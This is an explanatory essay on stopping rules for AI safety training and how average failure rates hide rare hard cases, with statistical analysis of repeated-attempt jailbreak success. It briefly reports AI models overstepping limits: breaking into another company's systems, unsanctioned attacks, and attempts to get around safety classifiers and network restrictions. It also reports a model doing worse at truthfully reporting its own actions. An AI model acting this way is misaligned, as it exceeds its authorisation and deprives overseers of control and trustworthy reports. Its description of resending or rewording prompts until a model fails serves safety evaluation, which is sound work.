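# Average-based stopping rules in safety training and the hard cases they leave

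## How safety training is judged to be finished

Safety training is meant to stop a language model from producing harmful outputs or taking harmful actions. It mostly comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers show the model examples of good replies, or score the replies it gives, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Developers decide when to end the training using a stopping rule, which consists of a measurement and a threshold. The measurement is very often an average over many test questions. A model can do well on such an average while repeatedly failing on a small number of hard cases.

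Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely. If a user asks for help forging a prescription, the training makes the model more likely to decline and explain how to get a real one. Adversarial training starts with a search for inputs that make the model fail. An attacking program might find that the model explains the forgery when the request is written as a scene in a play. The developers then train the model on that request too, paired with a safe reply. In unlearning, developers choose a body of knowledge to remove, called the forget set, such as everything about one private person, and train the model until it can no longer answer questions about it. They use questions on other subjects, called the retain set, to check that the model has kept the rest of its knowledge.

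### Prompts, outputs and judges

A prompt is the text that a model receives, whether a single question or a long conversation with documents in it. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. The resulting reply is called a sampled output. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and dangerous instructions on the next.

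A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*, the token's probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose that at temperature 1 the reply to a harmful request opens with "Sorry" 99 percent of the time and with "Sure" 1 percent of the time. The chance of "Sure" falls to about 0.01 percent at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 9 percent at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the reply never opens with "Sure". A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature at which it was measured.

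A judge then labels each output as safe or as a failure. Because there are many thousands of outputs, the judge is usually another language model following a written policy, though it can also be a person or a simple program. The failure probability of a prompt is the chance that the judge labels one sampled output to it a failure. The average failure rate is the mean of these probabilities over all prompts in the test set. Judges make mistakes, which distort the measured rate most when failures are rare. If a judge catches nine failures in ten but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of safe outputs, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent will appear to fail about 0.6 percent of the time, mostly because of wrongly flagged safe outputs.

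Testers often draw a single output per prompt and report the share of failures. This gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate but almost no information about any particular prompt. For example, two models might both fail 1 percent of the time on a test of 1,000 prompts. One model fails only on the same ten prompts, and does so at every attempt. Its failures lie in the tail over prompts, the small share of prompts with the highest failure probabilities. The other model has a 1 percent failure probability on every prompt, so its failures lie in the tail over outputs, the rare bad replies to prompts that it usually handles safely. One draw per prompt finds about ten failures in either model, whereas repeated draws would tell the models apart. Real models have failures of both kinds, and the difference matters to developers because they can train on ten bad prompts once they find them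 but have no such list when the failures are spread across all prompts.

### Ending a run, choosing a checkpoint, passing a release check

"Finished" can refer to several decisions, which different people may take weeks apart.

Optimisation ends when the weights stop changing. The training algorithm itself works on an average, either the loss (a measure of error averaged over a batch of examples) or the mean reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Developers can stop a run when the mean loss on examples kept out of training no longer falls. Many runs instead end when a fixed budget of steps or computing time runs out, whatever the safety scores are.

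OpenAI has described pausing training on safety grounds, in response to an incident rather than a test average. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During the pause, OpenAI tightened isolation, monitoring and its thresholds for alignment (how closely a model behaves as its developers intend). It restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a safety check to a decision that had until then depended mostly on budget.

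Developers next choose a checkpoint, one of the saved states of the model from a training run. The last checkpoint is not always the best, because further refusal training may make a model safer but also make it decline harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. Developers score the candidates on several tests and keep one. The average probably influences this decision more than any other, since ranking checkpoints usually means ranking their mean scores. Small differences between those means are easy to overread. If one checkpoint fails 12 times and another 20 on a test of 2,000 prompts with one output each, chance alone could readily produce that gap between equally safe models. And if developers pick the checkpoint with the lowest of many noisy failure rates, that rate will tend to understate the true one, so they need a fresh test to estimate it fairly.

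A model passes a release check when an organisation decides to let staff or the public use it. The organisation considers the model together with its filters, monitoring and limits on who gets access. Average scores are part of the evidence, along with human testers' findings and a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results published with the model, partly shows how testing during training informs this decision. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then decides based on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it. Most other results in the card come from the final snapshot alone, so they don't show how it compared with other snapshots from the same run.

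Laboratories seldom publish their rule for stopping safety training, if they have one. Much of the available evidence on averages therefore concerns the metrics that companies report and how researchers pick checkpoints in published experiments. How companies decide when to stop can only be inferred from this evidence.

### Refusal scores and saturated tests

Developers usually measure refusal by the share of harmful prompts that a model handles acceptably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the safe completion rate as its primary metric. An output counts as safe if neither its text nor any action the model takes breaks OpenAI's policies, so a careful partial answer can pass as well as a flat refusal. OpenAI ran these tests without its system-level safeguards to see how the model behaves on its own. Anthropic's counterpart is the harmless response rate. In its July system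 card, Anthropic reported high rates for Claude Opus 5 on single-turn harmful requests, meaning one message with no prior conversation.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on either measure, so both companies also test for over-refusal. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 among the recent models that refuse harmless requests least often. OpenAI plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, each averaged over prompts. It found a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning a gain on one without a loss on the other.

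Refusal tests become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models pass it nearly every time, and testers can then hardly use it to rank them. Suppose two models, with average failure rates of 0.2 and 0.05 percent, each produce one output for each of 500 prompts. The first fails four times as often as the second, but it still has a 37 percent chance of a perfect score (0.998 to the power of 500), compared with 78 percent for the second. A tester who sees two perfect scores has learned very little about which model is safer.

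OpenAI's older "Standard" refusal tests had reached roughly this state. OpenAI replaced them with Production Benchmarks, sets of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. It built these around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Without knowing how common such conversations are, nobody could conclude from a 90 percent score that one conversation in ten goes wrong, or even one harmful request in ten. OpenAI gives the same warning about its tests of behaviour towards users under 18, which also concentrate on difficult and unusual cases.

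Choosing prompts by past failure also makes models harder to compare. Suppose testers keep a prompt because an old model failed on it once, and that model actually fails on it 20 percent of the time. A new model with the same weakness will pass four times in five and seem to have fixed the problem, unless the testers also rerun the old model. Even then, the set contains the old model's weak spots and may contain none of the new one's. OpenAI acknowledges something close to this for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It expected earlier models to do worse on these prompts because attackers had designed them to defeat those models.

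The replacement tests focus more on hard prompts than the old ones did, but these are prompts on which previous models did badly, and the result is still an average. Replacing tests also makes it harder to track progress over time. Policies, judges and datasets change from one card to the next, and OpenAI advises against direct comparison with scores from older cards. Tests also continue to saturate. OpenAI has dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models saturate them, and GPT-6 Astra has already reached 99.99 percent on one of the newer suites.

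Other safety figures are rates over a broader range of work. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to enter a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. Rates over everyday work depend heavily on how rarely that work gives the model an occasion to misbehave, so they can't be compared directly with scores on hard test sets.

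### Pass marks for unlearning

Research on unlearning has more explicit criteria. One of the most common comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. They invented 200 authors, wrote twenty questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. Because the facts exist nowhere else, researchers can easily build a reference model that represents the ideal outcome by training it on the retain set but not on the authors to be forgotten. Successful unlearning should yield a model that resembles this reference model.

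*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) uses TOFU's test of whether an unlearned model resembles a reference model. Testers compute a Truth Ratio for each question in the forget set. This is the average length-adjusted probability that a model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer. A model that has retained the fact has a low ratio. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' ratios and gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large if both sets of ratios had the same underlying distribution. The unlearned model passes if p is above 0.1.

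This is an unusual use of a significance test, because a model passes when the test finds no difference, and small samples make differences hard to find. With TOFU's 10 percent forget set, which has 400 questions, the largest gap that passes is about 0.085, so about 34 of the 400 facts could remain fully intact and the model would still pass, provided its other ratios matched the reference exactly. With the 1 percent forget set of 40 questions, ten could remain, a quarter of the total. The criterion compares whole distributions rather than averages, but like an average, it tolerates a small group of bad cases.

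Passing is still hard. When Lizzo and Heck compared six standard methods with their own, UNLEARN, on three families of models, only UNLEARN got above 0.1 in English, with p-values from 0.215 to 0.315. FLAT, the nearest competitor, reached 0.084 on Llama 3. Gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from the answers in the forget set, reduced the model's measured usefulness to zero and still failed by a wide margin (p around 10⁻²² on Llama 3), because a model so badly damaged does not resemble the reference either. TOFU measures usefulness as the harmonic mean of nine measures of ability, which a single low score pulls down more than it would the ordinary mean. If eight measures were 0.8 and one was 0.1, the ordinary mean would be 0.72 and the harmonic mean 0.45. TOFU therefore has some protection against a single bad result in retained ability, but less in forgetting.

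The other common criterion is a plain average. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or mount cyberattacks. Unlearning counts as successful when accuracy falls close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, without a large drop in scores on general knowledge. How close to 25 percent it must fall is a matter of convention. A model that scores 28 percent may be guessing on every question and getting slightly lucky, or it may know 4 percent of the answers and guess the rest. WMDP also has no reference model for comparison, since retraining a large model without the relevant biology and chemistry would be very expensive.

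### What blocks a release

OpenAI has a written rule for releasing models, but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model at the next level, "Critical", also needs such safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a safety committee of the board oversees the process. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. To argue that the model's safeguards were sufficient, OpenAI cited, among other evidence, an average refusal rate of 91.5 percent on cyber jailbreak tests, but it did not name a rate that the model had to reach.

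OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) described expectations that the model would be much better at tasks done without human help. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

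The decision was reportedly based on comparing the model with an earlier one on particular behaviours. Unlike a single overall score, this kind of rule prevents a gain in one area from cancelling a loss in another, but the earlier model may be a poor standard. Jackson (2026) pointed out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that, on the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI's own tests had shown GPT-6 Astra to be the better aligned model. Jackson also reported that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. The failed check therefore ended one release and sent the model back for more training.

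On 18 November, OpenAI set out its wider procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, with stages for research, internal use and public release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI tests a model's alignment and how easily others can monitor it before employees can use it outside its isolated research environment. Some of these tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, and others replay records of real coding work to measure general tendencies. For public release, OpenAI adds further evaluations, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers. Staff also review the monitoring alerts from internal use. If the evidence falls short, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI may stop training or shelve the release.

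Some of these checks can hold a model back before the public hears of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before internal use. The board's committee has also twice formally requested a delay, according to court testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes the testimony.

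None of these documents turns the overall decision into a number, and the reasons go beyond a wish for discretion. In *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, to be used alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing (deliberate attempts to draw out bad behaviour). It had learned the limits of fixed tests when a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*). The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and trained the model further before letting a limited group of staff use it again.

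## How much failure a good average can hide

Suppose a model's average failure rate on a test is 1 percent. By itself, that average only loosely limits how bad the hidden cases can be.

### How many prompts can fail often

Markov's inequality gives the simplest limit. The share of prompts on which the model's failure probability is *t* or more is at most the average failure probability divided by *t*. With an average of 1 percent, the model could fail at least one time in ten on up to 10 percent of prompts, at least half the time on up to 2 percent, or every time on up to 1 percent. The limit holds because failure probabilities are never negative. If the model fails at least half the time on a share *s* of the prompts, those prompts add at least *s*/2 to the average, and the others cannot subtract from it. So *s*/2 is at most 1 percent, and *s* is at most 2 percent.

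The average alone can't give tighter limits than these, because some models reach them exactly. A model that fails half the time on 2 percent of prompts and never on the rest has an average failure rate of 1 percent. A model that fails 1 percent of the time on every prompt has the same average, but there is no prompt on which it fails anywhere near half the time.

Developers can also use the inequality to work out what average they need. If they know only the average and want to be sure that no more than one prompt in 10,000 fails at least half the time, they need an average failure rate of 0.005 percent or lower. A score of 99 percent means a failure rate 200 times that high.

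These figures are shares of the test prompts, but people don't choose their prompts at random from a test. If 2 percent of prompts fail half the time, an attacker who knows which ones and uses only those will succeed on half of all attempts, whatever the average failure rate.

### Small categories

Hard cases often have something in common, so a model with a high average score can still fail every time on one kind of request. For example, in a refusal test of 2,000 prompts, ten might ask for help secretly tracking a former partner. A model that helps with all ten and handles the other 1,990 properly scores 99.5 percent.

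A category's weight in the average depends on how many such prompts the test's writers included, which may not match how often people make these requests or how much harm a failure does. If 5 percent of harmful requests in real use were of this kind, the model would fail on at least 5 percent of all harmful requests, ten times the rate in the test.

The average can improve even while a category gets worse. Suppose ten of the 2,000 prompts are about tracking a partner. An early checkpoint fails on 30 prompts, including two of those ten, and a later one fails on 15, including all ten. The score rises from 98.5 to 99.25 percent, so developers who rank checkpoints by their averages would keep the later one, even though it fails on every request about tracking a partner.

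Medical imaging researchers described this problem before language models were in wide use, and called it hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets of cases. These subsets tended to be rare, poorly labelled, hard to tell apart or affected by misleading cues. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a well-known chest X-ray model that was much worse at spotting a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. Because a drain is the usual treatment, the model did worst on patients who had probably not been treated yet, for whom a diagnosis was most useful.

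A separate score for each category would expose the ten failures in the refusal test, but only if testers had defined the category. *No Subclass Left Behind* points out that important subclasses often have no labels, and sometimes nobody has identified them. Testers may sort prompts by topic when the failures depend on the language of the request or on how late it comes in a conversation. Small categories also give small samples, so even if the model had passed all ten tracking prompts, its true failure rate on such requests could plausibly have been as high as 26 percent.

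### What a test with no failures rules out

That 26 percent comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. Suppose testers draw *n* prompts at random, take one output for each, and see no failures. If the true average failure rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

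(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −*r*, which holds when *r* is small. The result is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For ten prompts, the rule gives 30 percent, while the exact equation gives 26 percent. For 1,000 prompts, both give about 0.3 percent. To support the 0.005 percent average mentioned above, testers would need 60,000 outputs without a failure.

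A service that handles 10 million requests a day could fail on 0.3 percent of them, or 30,000 a day. It would still have a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 1,000 prompts without a failure. This assumes that the requests resemble the test prompts. If only one request in 100 does, those requests would produce 300 failures a day, and the test gives no information about the rest.

The true rate may be far below this upper bound. Treating the bound as an estimate has caused problems in drug safety monitoring. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators recommend using the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

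When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to safety tests. If a judge finds no failures in 1,000 outputs but catches only nine failures in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to 0.33 percent.

It is harder to say what corresponds to the number of patients, because testers can add prompts or take more outputs per prompt. Suppose they take ten outputs for each of 100 prompts and see no failures. With 1,000 clean outputs, the average failure rate on those 100 prompts is probably below 0.3 percent. But the testers have sampled only 100 of the prompts people might send. By the rule of three, up to about 3 percent of all those prompts could produce a failure every time. Taking more outputs from the same 100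 prompts would not lower this figure.

A count of zero can be stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99 percent of people report having had no burglary. Safety testers can't get close to that coverage because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited.

### The same average under repeated attempts

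The two models from the previous section, each with an average failure rate of 1 percent, also endanger different users. One, the uniform model, fails 1 percent of the time on every prompt, while the other, the concentrated model, always fails on the same 1 percent of prompts.

If someone sends the same prompt *k* times, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the prompt's failure probability. The any-of-*k* rate is the share of prompts that fail at least once in *k* attempts. With 100 attempts at every prompt, this rate is 63 percent for the uniform model (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 1 percent for the concentrated model. On a test of 1,000 prompts, each model would produce around 1,000 failures in 100,000 outputs, but the uniform model would spread them over some 630 prompts and the concentrated model over ten.

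The uniform model is most dangerous when a user is persistent. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can resend the request until the model complies, which takes 100 attempts on average and works for any request. Ordinary users who ask once all face the same small risk of a bad reply, and if they get one, a second try will probably produce a good reply.

The concentrated model endangers people whose requests fall within the failing 1 percent. Someone in a mental health crisis might describe it in words that always get a harmful reply, while most other users would never see one. An attacker whose request falls outside the failing 1 percent gains nothing by resending it, but can reword it. If each rewording is like a fresh random draw from the test's prompts, 100 rewordings have the same 63 percent chance of producing at least one failure. An attacker who finds a failure has a prompt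 that works every time and can share it.

Every other model with a 1 percent average falls between these two. The chance of at least one failure rises more and more slowly as *p* increases, so the any-of-*k* rate falls when one prompt's failure probability goes up and another's goes down by the same amount, widening the gap between them. The rate is therefore highest when all prompts are equally likely to fail. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) notes that putting the mean probability into the formula can overstate how often models solve problems in repeated attempts when the problems differ in difficulty. The any-of-*k* rate can't be lower than the average, because a prompt is at least as likely to fail in *k* attempts as in one. An average of 1 percent is thus compatible with any rate between 1 and 63 percent after 100 attempts.

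*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) reports tests of Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, on 5,694 prompts from the safety test AIRBench. One run sampled five outputs per prompt, and a separate run sampled 150. The share of unsafe outputs was 0.63 percent in both, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output rose from 84 to 290. At that average, about 3,500 prompts would have failed at least once in the longer run if every prompt were equally likely to fail, and about 36 if the failures all came from prompts that failed every time. Gemma's failures were therefore much closer to the concentrated extreme, though 214 of the 290 prompts had produced no unsafe outputs in the shorter run.

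Some of those 214 may be due to the judge's mistakes. Its verdicts matched a human rater's on 80 percent of the 200 outputs checked. The longer run produced about 854,000 outputs, so even a judge that wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000 would have raised around 85 false alarms, many of them on prompts with no real failures.

### When failure probabilities vary

In most models, the failure probability *p* varies from prompt to prompt and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that a prompt has not failed after *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the any-of-*k* rate is 1 minus the average of this chance over all prompts. For a single prompt, the chance shrinks exponentially, because each further attempt multiplies it by the same factor. But when researchers averaged over whole test sets, they often found that the share of prompts that had not yet failed shrank much more slowly, following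 a power law. The share was proportional to *k*⁻ᵇ for some positive number *b*, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten always cuts it by the same proportion.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the two fit together. They write of successes, since they study solved problems and successful attacks, and a successful attack is a failure of the model. Their theorem concerns the density of failure probabilities, meaning how thickly prompts are packed around each value of *p*. If the density near zero behaves like *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹ for some constant *C*, then for large *k* the share of prompts that have never failed is approximately

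*C* Γ(*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. They also proved the converse. If the share falls as a power law with exponent *b*, the density must behave like *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero, provided that it is reasonably smooth there and that no block of prompts has a failure probability of exactly zero. Strictly, the theorem is about the negative logarithm of the any-of-*k* rate, but this is almost equal to the share of prompts without a failure once that share is small.

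After *k* attempts, almost all prompts with a failure probability well above 1/*k* have failed, so most of the remaining prompts are below about 1/*k*. If the density is *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹, the share of prompts below 1/*k* is (*C*/*b*)*k*⁻ᵇ, which has the right exponent. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gets the exact constant by substituting *z* = *pk*. For large *k*, (1 − *z*/*k*)ᵏ approaches *e*⁻ᶻ, and the remaining integral of *e*⁻ᶻ*z*ᵇ⁻¹ is Γ(*b*) by definition.

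The beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, allows a full calculation. Its density is

*p*ᵇ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᶜ⁻¹ / B(*b*, *c*)

where B(*b*, *c*) = Γ(*b*)Γ(*c*)/Γ(*b* + *c*) makes the total area equal to 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − *p*)ᵏ simply replaces *c* with *c* + *k* in the numerator. The share of prompts without a failure after *k* attempts is therefore

B(*b*, *c* + *k*) / B(*b*, *c*) = [Γ(*b* + *c*)/Γ(*c*)] × [Γ(*c* + *k*)/Γ(*b* + *c* + *k*)]

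The first bracket does not depend on *k*, and the second is close to *k*⁻ᵇ for large *k*. So the share falls as a power law with exponent *b*, as the theorem requires.

With *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 9.9, the average failure probability, *b*/(*b* + *c*), is again 1 percent. The table shows the share of prompts that have failed at least once under the beta, uniform and concentrated models.

| Attempts per prompt | Uniform model | Beta model | Concentrated model |
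|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 1% |

Half of the beta model's prompts have not failed after 10,000 attempts, and about 40% would still not have failed after 100,000.

To test the theory, Schaeffer and colleagues used two existing datasets of repeated attempts, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem or prompt. In one, Pythia language models tried to solve 128 mathematics problems. In the other, attackers tried to jailbreak several companies' models with 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance of having had no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while most of the averages across problems or prompts followed power laws. For text attacks, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini. Based on the curve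 fitted for GPT-4o, attacks would succeed on about 3 percent of prompts at the first attempt, 55 percent within 100 attempts and 91 percent within 10,000.

The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model whose any-of-*k* rate rose faster than any power law. The attackers had broken it on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of very resistant prompts to slow the rise. A power law here is therefore a sign that some prompts take many attempts to succeed, and a model that doesn't follow one may be less safe.

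These exponents call for caution. In the jailbreak data, sampling stopped at the first success on each prompt, and the attempts came in batches of 60, so they were not the simple independent draws that the theory assumes. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because test designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in tests that produce power laws. A new safety test may well not follow one.

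*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also stresses that the power law applies only when *k* is large. Suppose the share of prompts without a failure after *k* attempts is 0.9/√*k* + 0.1/*k*⁰·¹. The first term is larger up to about 240 attempts, so a tester who stopped there might mistake it for the whole law. The tester would then predict that 0.9 percent of prompts would have no failure after 10,000 attempts, but the true share would be 4.9 percent.

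### What else testers need to know

The exponent describes the model's safest prompts, those with failure probabilities close to zero, and does not limit how many prompts fail often. The beta model would have the same exponent if it also included a category of prompts that always fail. Without that category, only about two in 100,000 of its prompts would fail at least half the time, far fewer than the 2 percent that Markov's inequality allows for its average. To bound the number of prompts that fail often, testers need some measure of how much failure probabilities vary.

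Sampling two outputs per prompt gives a first indication of how concentrated the failures are. A prompt that fails with probability *p* fails both times with probability *p*², so the share of prompts that fail twice estimates the average of *p*². In a test of 1,000 prompts, about ten would fail twice under the concentrated model, and most likely none under the uniform one. Markov's inequality applies to *p*² as well. A prompt that fails at least half the time has a *p*² of at least 1/4, so the share of such prompts is at most four times the average of *p*².

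Suppose testers take two outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and no prompt fails twice. If *p* is a prompt's chance of failing, the rule of three puts the average of *p*² probably below 0.03 percent, which would mean that at most 0.12 percent of prompts fail at least half the time. Taking one output for each of 20,000 prompts would give a more precise average failure rate, but if that average were 1 percent, up to 2 percent of prompts could still fail at least half the time.

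Sampling more outputs per prompt reveals more about the spread of failure rates across prompts. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows this for coins of unknown bias. If people flip many coins twice each and see all four combinations of heads and tails equally often, nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because widely varying biases would have produced two heads or two tails more often. One flip per coin would have shown only that the average bias was one half. In general, if *p* is a coin's probability of heads, *t* flips per coin carry information only about the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*ᵗ. With one output per prompt, testers therefore learn only the average failure rate, however many prompts they use.

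Tian and colleagues also showed how accurately someone can reconstruct the whole distribution. They measured the error as the average distance the probabilities would have to move to turn the estimate into the true distribution. With enough coins, their method has an error of about π/*t*, and no method can always do better than a constant divided by *t*. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) found that the standard technique of choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely achieves the same rate when *t* is small compared with the number of coins.

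These guarantees are too coarse for rare failures. The uniform and concentrated models differ by only about 0.02 on this measure, so the π/*t* guarantee does not ensure that testers can tell them apart until they have taken around 160 outputs per prompt. In practice, two outputs per prompt would be enough. The guarantee requires more because it also has to cover distributions that are much harder to tell apart.

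To estimate the any-of-*k* rate at very large *k*, testers need to know how many prompts have failure probabilities near zero, but the number of attempts limits how small a probability repeated sampling can measure. With 10,000 attempts per prompt, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure probabilities below about one in 10,000. Half of the beta model's prompts would show no failures in a test of that size, and the test could not distinguish those with a failure probability of one in 20,000 from those with a probability of one in a billion.

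## Why training leaves some cases unfixed

Safety training can leave hard cases unfixed for several reasons. The model improves so slowly on some cases that training ends before they are fixed. On others, training gives the model nothing to learn from or pushes it toward conflicting responses. Longer training helps with only some of these problems.

### A toy model of slow progress

Purely as an illustration, suppose that a language model can give two replies to a prompt, a safe one and a failure. Each reply's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score (softmax), as with tokens at temperature 1. If *z* is the failure's score minus the safe reply's score, the failure probability is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ).

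Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, usually minimises cross-entropy. Here that is −ln(1 − *p*), which grows as the safe reply becomes less likely. Its slope with respect to *z* is *p*, so each step lowers *z* by an amount proportional to *p*. A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Treating the steps as continuous gives

d*z*/d*t* = −*rp*

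d*p*/d*t* = −*rp*²(1 − *p*) ≈ −*rp*²

where *r* is the effective learning rate for this prompt and the approximation holds when *p* is small. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, raises the expected reward instead. If a safe reply earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward is 1 − *p*, and its slope leads to the same approximate equation. The solution is

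*p*(*t*) = 1/(1/*p*₀ + *rt*)

where *p*₀ is the failure probability at the start. Each tenfold cut therefore takes about ten times as many steps as the one before. With *r* = 1, going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes 900 steps, and going on to 0.01 percent takes another 9,000.

The effective learning rate varies between prompts. It is low if the training data contain few similar prompts, or if training on other prompts keeps undoing the progress. Suppose that 99 percent of cases have *r* = 1, the other 1 percent have *r* = 0.01, and all of them start with a failure probability of 0.5.

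| Steps | Common cases | Rare cases | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98% | 33% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 8.3% | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.98% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 0.002% |

After 1,000 steps, the average failure rate is about 0.18 percent, but the rare cases still fail about 8 percent of the time. Developers who stopped once the average fell below 1 percent would stop after about 140 steps, when the rare cases still failed 30 percent of the time. The table slightly understates failure rates because the approximation is poor when *p* is large. Under the exact equations, the rare cases fail about 10 percent of the time after 1,000 steps of cross-entropy training and 13 percent after 1,000 steps of policy-gradient training.

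The decline is also slow when there are more than two replies. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proved that, with any fixed number of options and learning rates of at most 1, the gap between the expected reward and the best possible reward eventually shrinks no faster than a constant divided by *t*. The formula cannot predict how long a real run will take, however, because language models share weights across prompts, so training on one prompt can speed up or reverse progress on another.

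### Failures that never come up, and prompts that always fail

In the toy model, every step uses the exact gradient, averaged over all possible replies. In practice, reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from sampled replies. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has only about an 8 percent chance of appearing in 800 samples (1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰). If it doesn't appear, the algorithm cannot penalise it directly. Its probability may still fall, because raising the probability of other replies leaves less for this one, or because the model generalises from a similar failure that did appear.

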